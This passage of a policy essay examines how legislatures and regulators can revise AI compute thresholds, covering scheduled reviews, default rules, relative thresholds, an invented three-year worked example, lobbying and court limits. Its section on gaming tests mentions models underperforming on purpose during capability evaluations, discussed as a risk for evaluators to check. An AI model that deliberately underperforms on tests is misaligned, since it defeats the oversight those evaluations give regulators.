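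The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed to advise California preferred the wider kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends choosing a metric based on what the rule is meant to achieve. A rule meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or staff numbers, one meant to prevent misuse could use test results, and one meant to address widespread disruption could use the number of users. An agency that can only adjust a compute threshold can't follow that advice if compute turns out to be the wrong metric.

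Changing a metric through delegated power can also be slow. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline, or by letting an agency put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards.

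Officials can move fast when they want to, but that doesn't make up for starting late. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in October 2023, it skipped the usual 30-day wait. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip designers who worked around a threshold that "I'm going to control it the very next day". Yet the department had taken a year to close the gap that Nvidia used.

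### A review that somebody can enforce

A fixed review date makes it harder to postpone the start of a review. A date alone is not enough for what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, which requires a commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch and an organised effort to collect new evidence in time for the review. They examined 32 American initiatives to review old rules, and only five met both conditions.

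Many of the others did little in practice. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Road-safety officials repeatedly studied how past rules had worked, but staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the findings to change a rule.

The air-quality programme did better. In a last-minute addition to a 1977 law, Congress required a review of each standard every five years. The EPA missed deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to, but it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. Few people will fund research into whether a threshold is right if everyone treats it as permanent, and the prospect of another review gave people a reason to look for evidence. Congress paid for extra research on particles, and scientists planned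 a ten-year programme around the coming decisions.

All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence apart from those who changed the rules. Outside scientists check the EPA's summary of the research before its policy staff consider a new limit. In aviation, Congress moved the accident investigators out of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the investigators' advice. By 2010 the investigators had made well over 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the authorities had carried out more than 80% of them.

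In California's yearly review under SB 53, a department advises and the legislature decides, but the legislature doesn't have to respond. Requiring it to answer in writing would be a modest improvement. A 1946 law already requires American agencies to explain why when they refuse a request to amend a rule.

There is some evidence that scheduled reviews are useful, though critics object that agencies treat them as box-ticking. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which every agency said that reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval. The agencies were judging their own work, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference that extended the idea of scheduled reviews to driverless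 cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Defaults and expiry dates

A review also needs a rule for what happens if nobody acts. Under the final text of SB 1047, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force after January 2027 until a state agency adopted a new one. Climate negotiators used the same default for their warming potentials. This default avoids a gap in the law, but it lets anyone who prefers the old number, and is able to delay a new one, keep the old number in force.

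A legislature could set a compute threshold that halves every year unless the agency sets another value. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 1.25 × 10^25, roughly in line with the slowest published estimate of progress in training methods. At the fastest estimate, the compute needed for the same ability would by then be 27 times lower than the new threshold. The formula would help only if the legislature guessed the rate of progress fairly well.

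Counting effective compute instead of raw operations would build this adjustment into the unit, but it would not account for reasons to loosen a rule, such as better protection against misuse.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule disappears if they do nothing. But the main American law on export controls expired in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018, so for 17 years the deadline did not force anyone to reconsider the policy. Expiry also helps opponents of a rule, who only have to block its renewal. Letting only the number expire, with a temporary replacement already written into the law, seems safer than letting the duties lapse as well.

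### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A relative threshold needs no further decisions once it is in force, but somebody has to know the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a version that would be easier to follow, in which a regulator sets the threshold at the start of a three-month period, based on the largest run at that time, and keeps it fixed until the period ends.

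In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for AI systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. They acknowledge that defining the frontier by time also has problems. If progress slowed, the audits would cover very few systems, because last year's best would be almost as good as this year's, while faster progress would bring in a great many. They ask that any threshold written into audit rules be changeable, because a metric that works today may work less well in a year.

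### Three rules over three years

An example with invented numbers shows how the choices differ. Four developers each release one model a year. The largest training run grows fourfold annually, and an outside body scores every model's ability. The first rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The second covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so its threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP in the first year, 8 × 10^25 in the second and 3.2 × 10^26 in the third. The third rule covers any model that either exceeds 10^26 FLOP or scores at least 150.

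| Year | Model | Training compute | Score | Fixed 10^26 | Tenth of largest run | 10^26 or score of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest run | 2 × 10^26 | 160 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 1 | Efficient | 6 × 10^25 | 158 | – | Covered | Covered |
| 1 | Ordinary | 3 × 10^25 | 110 | – | Covered | – |
| 1 | Small | 2 × 10^24 | 95 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Largest run | 8 × 10^26 | 175 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
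| 2 | Efficient | 7 × 10^25 | 176 | – | – | Covered |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1.2 × 10^26 | 125 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2 | Small | 4 × 10^24 | 125 | – | – | – |
| 3 | Largest run | 3.2 × 10^27 | 190 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3 | Efficient | 8 × 10^25 | 192 | – | – | Covered |
| 3 | Ordinary | 2 × 10^26 | 138 | Covered | – | Covered |
| 3 | Small | 8 × 10^24 | 152 | – | – | Covered |

In the second and third years, the efficient model has the highest score, but neither rule based on compute alone covers it. The relative threshold covers the model at first, then rises above its training compute because a competitor's training runs keep growing.

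The combined rule covers the efficient model every year. By the third year it also covers every other model, including an ordinary one 54 points behind the best. Whether the efficient model should be covered depends on the law's purpose. It is 40 points behind the best, so a rule aimed at the most advanced models could exclude it by requiring a score within 20 points of the best. A rule aimed at preventing help with biological weapons should cover it, however far ahead the best models are.

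What the law covers depends heavily on the word "or". If the law required both more than 10^26 FLOP and a score of 150, it would cover only the largest run each year. SB 1047's drafters made this kind of change when they replaced a capability test joined by "or" with a cost test joined by "and".

Executive Order 14110 used a simpler test, which covered a model if it passed either a general compute threshold or a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest extending that approach, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers. Each added threshold creates new disputes, such as how much biological data a model must be trained on to count as a biological model.

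A test score also comes too late to trigger a duty to secure a model during training. Somebody has to test models below the compute threshold, too. In the example, a duty to test anything above 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough to find the small model in the third year.

### Exceptions in both directions

A regulator can also correct a threshold one model at a time. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 is the clearest case in AI law. A 2026 US executive order has a looser version, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and gives the director of the National Security Agency the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can't train a model to do well or badly on tests they haven't seen, but they also can't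 tell in advance whether the order will apply to them.

Exemptions work in the other direction. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models that a threshold has caught by mistake, such as the ordinary model in the example. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a more systematic method, taken from American chemicals law. The EPA keeps a list of chemicals already known to be in use, and treats anything missing from it as new and in need of approval. A regulator could likewise treat AI models as frontier models until it understood what they could do.

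Both powers depend on having enough competent staff. An office that can examine 15 models a year will not find every dangerous small model or promptly release every harmless large one from the rules, and it may concentrate on the companies that complain most.

### Two metrics side by side

Before replacing a metric, a regulator could ask companies to report both the old and new ones for a year or two. Suppose it found that 12 models exceeded 10^26 FLOP and that 12 scored at least 155 on the new metric. A threshold of 155 would then cover the same number of models, though probably not the same ones. Officials who preferred 170 would have to defend it openly as a looser rule. New York changed its time horizon and its targets in one bill, which made it harder to distinguish better measurement from weaker targets.

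Countries already do some parallel reporting on climate, since they report each gas by mass and may add a second metric. But the second metric can remain supplementary indefinitely, so a law would need to set a date by which the regulator either adopts the new metric or explains why not. For AI, parallel reporting would also show how closely compute and ability still track each other, which legislators now have to infer from what companies choose to publish.

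### Votes on a treaty's numbers

Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the adjustment vote in Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and widen it by stating that a vote may add or replace a metric.

McCray and colleagues mention the whaling convention as another treaty with provisions for adapting to new information. Its members can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but a government that objects in time is not bound by the change. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. A military power would probably insist on a similar right to object before joining an AI treaty, and its opting out would matter much more than Norway's. Voting also achieves little in an agreement between two governments, such as the United States and China, because any majority needs both of them. They would have to rely on agreed review dates or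 a technical body that both trusted.

### The cost to companies

McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make a company comply with a rule that may soon change. They suspect that many firms would prefer a badly conceived rule to one that keeps changing and upsetting their plans.

Arnold and Bernardo answer that a law can make changes predictable. It can set review dates, list the evidence officials must consider, require notice and limit how much the threshold can change. It can also apply a new threshold only to training runs that start later, just as the Kyoto negotiators applied revisions only to later targets.

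Giving notice has a drawback, however, because training methods keep improving while the old threshold applies. That seems tolerable if the notice is short and the regulator can designate an urgent case in the meantime. A fixed number isn't fully predictable for companies either, because the legislature may eventually lose patience with it and make a large change.

### Lobbying

A metric that is easy to revise gives lobbyists more chances to influence it. Computer makers repeatedly won higher export thresholds, sometimes with very little analysis to support them. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups dislike repeated reviews because companies can better afford to contest the same issue every few years.

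Putting the number in a statute moves the lobbying to the legislature, where SB 53's opponents got the Attorney General's updating power removed. An agency at least has to give reasons that a court or an auditor can check, as the GAO did with the export thresholds. The GAO's criticism didn't stop the thresholds from being raised, so publishing reasons is a partial remedy. Independent evidence helps more if the law requires officials to explain why they have departed from it.

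### Limits from American courts

Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small, and a court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright*, so a judge would now choose the reading that seemed more faithful to the law. If an agency interpreted an undefined "frontier model" as one above 10^25 FLOP, a judge could reject that reading.

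Congress can avoid most of the problem by stating that the agency may define the term and update it. The wording matters because an agency allowed to change a compute threshold may not be allowed to replace compute with another measure. Congress must also give some guidance on how to use the power, and a clear purpose clause would supply much of it. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking such guidance only twice, both times in 1935, and it upheld another broad delegation in 2025. Under a separate doctrine, courts require explicit authorisation for decisions of great economic or political importance, which is another reason to be specific.

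These limits apply to federal agencies. The American AI statutes that now set thresholds are state laws, and state courts apply their own rules on delegation.

### Tests that developers can game

A capability test can underestimate a model that underperforms on purpose. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability thresholds mean little without rigorous testing. Evaluators should check for deliberate underperformance, try to improve the model's results with extra training or tools, and set the threshold low enough to leave a margin of safety. In the invented example, a regulator worried about abilities at 150 might set the threshold at 140.

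Tests also go out of date as models get better at them. A law can allow for this by naming the ability it covers and letting a regulator choose the test, replace its questions and keep some of them secret. Outsiders should run the tests or be able to repeat them. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier New York AI rule let companies judge for themselves whether it applied, and warn of a widespread lack of visible compliance. Keeping a compute threshold alongside the test gives some protection, since a developer that games the test may still exceed the threshold and fall under the rule.

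### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

Some rules are easier to tighten than to weaken. The energy law behind the motor dispute forbids the department from weakening an appliance efficiency standard it has issued. In 2004 a federal appeals court relied on that ban to block a weaker standard for air conditioners.

There is a reasonable case for doing the same with AI thresholds, since a dangerous model that a rule misses could do irreversible damage. Companies that a rule covers by mistake will also say so. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars accidentally covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature soon had to repeal and replace it. But people whom a missed model might harm usually don't know that the rule missed it.

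But if a rule can only be tightened, regulators can't correct it when they make it too strict. In practice, the wait that Congress imposed in 1998 slowed only increases in the threshold, because officials never lowered it. The wait left them processing notices for fairly ordinary computers. An agency may also hesitate to tighten a rule if it can't undo the decision, and companies will fight the change harder.

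It also isn't always clear whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. If the regulator in the example replaced the fixed threshold with a score of 150 in the third year, the rule would start covering the efficient and small models and stop covering the ordinary one. A strict ban on loosening could block that change, even though the change would probably improve the rule. Arnold and Bernardo even suggest the opposite default for openly released models, which they would exempt until a regulator showed that the models materially increased a specific risk.

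A milder version would let the regulator lower a threshold faster than it could raise one. A lower threshold could take effect immediately, but it would expire after a year unless the regulator had taken public comments and confirmed the change. The regulator would have to consult before raising the threshold. American agencies already issue rules that take effect before the comment period, so most of the procedure exists, but no AI law has yet combined these steps in this way.
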